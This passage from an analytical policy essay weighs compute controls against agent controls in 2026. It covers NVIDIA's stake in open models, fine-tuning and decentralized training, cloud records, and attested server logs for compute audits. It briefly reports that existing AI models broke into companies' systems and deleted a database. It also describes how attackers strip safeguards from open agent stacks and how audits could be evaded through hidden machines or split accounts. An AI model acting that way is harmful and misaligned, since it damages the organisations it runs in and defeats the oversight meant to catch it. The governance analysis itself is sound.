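NVIDIA's interests have extended beyond chips since September, when it paid about $13 billion for Hugging Face, the victim of the breach and a leading platform for sharing open models. In GamesBeat's *AI industry forms Open Secure AI Alliance for safety*, Huang argues that blanket restrictions on open models would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that he said American companies should be free to use Chinese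 open models. Both positions would benefit NVIDIA, whether or not they are correct.

thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, accuses Huang of making self-serving arguments, though he thinks Huang usually avoids claims that are provably false. He discloses that he owns NVIDIA shares himself, so his criticism runs against his own financial interest. The labs that want to slow down have interests too. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google face an antitrust lawsuit that calls their agreement to do so "self-serving". Without a waiver, such lawsuits make a joint slowdown riskier, so Huang's position on antitrust law also protects NVIDIA's sales, whatever his reasons for it.

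Huang may still be right about sandboxes. An enterprise can inspect and test OpenShell's code without trusting NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites this as an advantage of open tools. But nobody can check his claim that society can wait to make new rules by reading code, so the company's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence from somebody else.

### When the dangerous model already exists

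Few people claim that limits on compute would be enough on their own. The hardwired pause comes closest among the proposals of 2026, though it also calls for chips that block unapproved models. Limits on training would be enough only if all the unacceptable models were yet to be built and existing ones stayed roughly as dangerous as they are now.

The incidents of 2026 count against the first condition because models that already existed broke into real companies' systems and deleted a real database. A pause in training would leave those models available, and if developers moved chips from research to serving customers, more copies could run.

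Existing models can also become more capable without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example, 1% is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 750 H100s about nine days at the speed assumed there. Ansari attributes an agent's capability to the software around the model as much as to the model itself, so a better harness can add abilities with no training at all.

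Restricting access to large data centres may not prevent this kind of work either. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that volunteers' machines around the world trained over a network anyone could join. The model is far smaller than a frontier model, and training over long distances remains harder than in a single data centre. The reported ratio of training to inference compute was about 1:4, which also makes it difficult to label a job as training or inference.

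Published weights are the biggest problem for a policy based only on compute, because people can copy the file without buying a chip. In the illustrative calculation, one H100 at a tenth of its full speed supports five agents, so an eight-chip server supports forty. To prevent people from running agents on such servers, a government would have to control individual machines in universities and ordinary companies, but Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving such small-scale computing alone.

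According to NVIDIA's alliance statement, safety depends on the whole agent stack, including identity, permissions and logs, not only on whether the weights are open. This is right for an enterprise that wants to use an open model safely, but an attacker controls the whole stack and can remove any part that gets in the way. Controls on an outside platform can remain in place, as Ansari notes, but they help only if the attacker has to use that platform.

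Potential victims can still protect themselves without knowing who runs the attacking model. A bank can limit payments, for example, and a company can keep backups out of an agent's reach. Limits on compute can also reduce how many agents an attacker runs and how long each one reasons, even if they can't reduce either to zero.

Compute controls work best on models that don't exist yet. If they delay a more capable generation by a year, defenders can use that time to repair sandboxes, write better policies and test monitors against agents of known strength. This would make Huang's fifth premise more plausible, because agent controls would have to keep up with slower progress. No experiment has shown how much safety such a delay would add, and it would add little if companies used the year to deploy more agents with the same careless permissions.

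### Cloud and chip companies on both paths

A cloud company may host both an enterprise's agents and a developer's training run. Ansari argues that the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, so the same duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle apply to both training and inference.

A cloud company can realistically investigate a large training customer, because that customer signs a big contract and uses thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is harder to check because it arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and staff could not contact the sender of every one.

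| Record | Use in controlling agents | Use in controlling compute |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and owners | Find who is responsible for an agent | Check export rules and find divided training runs |
| Chips and hours used | Notice an unexpected swarm | Estimate the size of a training run |
| Software running on a server | Confirm that a sandbox or monitor is present | Confirm what kind of job the chips are doing |
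| Network connections | Block a forbidden destination | Help tell training from inference |

The uses in the table follow from what each record contains. The same company may also be able to stop both activities by closing an account. This makes the company convenient for regulators to work with, but it also creates a dangerous single point of failure.

NVIDIA is in a similar position one level further down. It supplies the OpenShell runtime, the Sentry monitor and chips for training, and its location software already reports on hardware at foreign cloud companies. According to 董, Huang also said that NVIDIA would never deliver computing power to systems whose evaluation excludes people. Taken literally, this means a private company would set a condition on who may buy compute, although it is unclear how NVIDIA would check that buyers meet it.

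Neither kind of company can cover everything. Ansari concludes from earlier research that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave open models ungoverned.

### Using server records in a compute audit

Lifland wants auditors to verify how AI companies divide their compute between research, safety and customers. Servers that produce attested records, meaning signed evidence of their hardware and software, might make this easier. The idea of combining agent monitoring with compute audits in this way is an inference from how the systems work. Such an audit might proceed as follows:

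1. A protected processor in each server records which program ran, on which chips and for how long, and signs the record with a key that the server's owner can't copy.
2. The auditor checks the signatures and adds up the chip-hours.
3. The auditor compares the total with the company's report, and the number of servers with its purchases and electricity use.

This would make it harder to change the figures afterwards, and a company that wanted to falsify the record would have to do so while the job was running. An attested record could also help with safeguards by showing that a monitor was active on a particular server throughout a job.

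A machine hidden from the auditor would produce no record, so the company would still need a trustworthy inventory of its chips. Attestation also doesn't prove what a program was used for, only that it ran, and a coding agent that improves the company's next model may use the same program as one that repairs a customer's website. A monitor between agents and a model could record requests to that model and still miss a training run, because the chips in a training run exchange data over their own fast connections.

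The records would also have to cover chips from different manufacturers. thezvi wrote in April that Anthropic trained and ran its models mainly on Google's and Amazon's chips, so an audit based only on NVIDIA's technology could miss most of a leading developer's compute. NVIDIA would also be vouching for hardware it had sold to customers whose growth it depends on. An audit needs a common format for the signed records and an independent body that can examine the monitoring processors.

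Privacy depends on who may read which records. One possible division would be:

| Reader | What the reader would receive | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Full records of its own agents | What its employees asked the agents to do |
| Cloud company | Account, chips, hours and type of software | How much business a customer does, and when |
| Compute auditor | Signed totals and a sample of the developer's own jobs | The developer's research plans |
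| Government | The auditor's findings, and more after a court order | Customers' documents, if the government widens its access |

Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology. Removing the text of the requests helps, but the number the invoice agent sends each night would still reveal roughly how many bills the company receives, which might interest a competitor. A foreign government's auditors might learn the same about companies that have never trained a model.

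Leaving out the text of requests also makes it easier to hide research in a friendly company's customer account. An auditor who read the requests might recognise the research, but would also read honest customers' contracts and medical letters.

Auditors could reduce this conflict by ignoring small accounts and asking only the heaviest users for explanations. The invoice agent's account could be small enough to ignore. If the agent handles forty invoices a day and uses 50,000 tokens on each, it uses 4 × 10^17 FLOP a day on the model assumed above, about one five-thousandth of what the swarm uses. But a developer could divide its research among thousands of small accounts, and Ansari lists requests spread over false accounts among the threats to inference controls. To catch that, the cloud company would have to find out who is behind each small account, including the invoice agent's.
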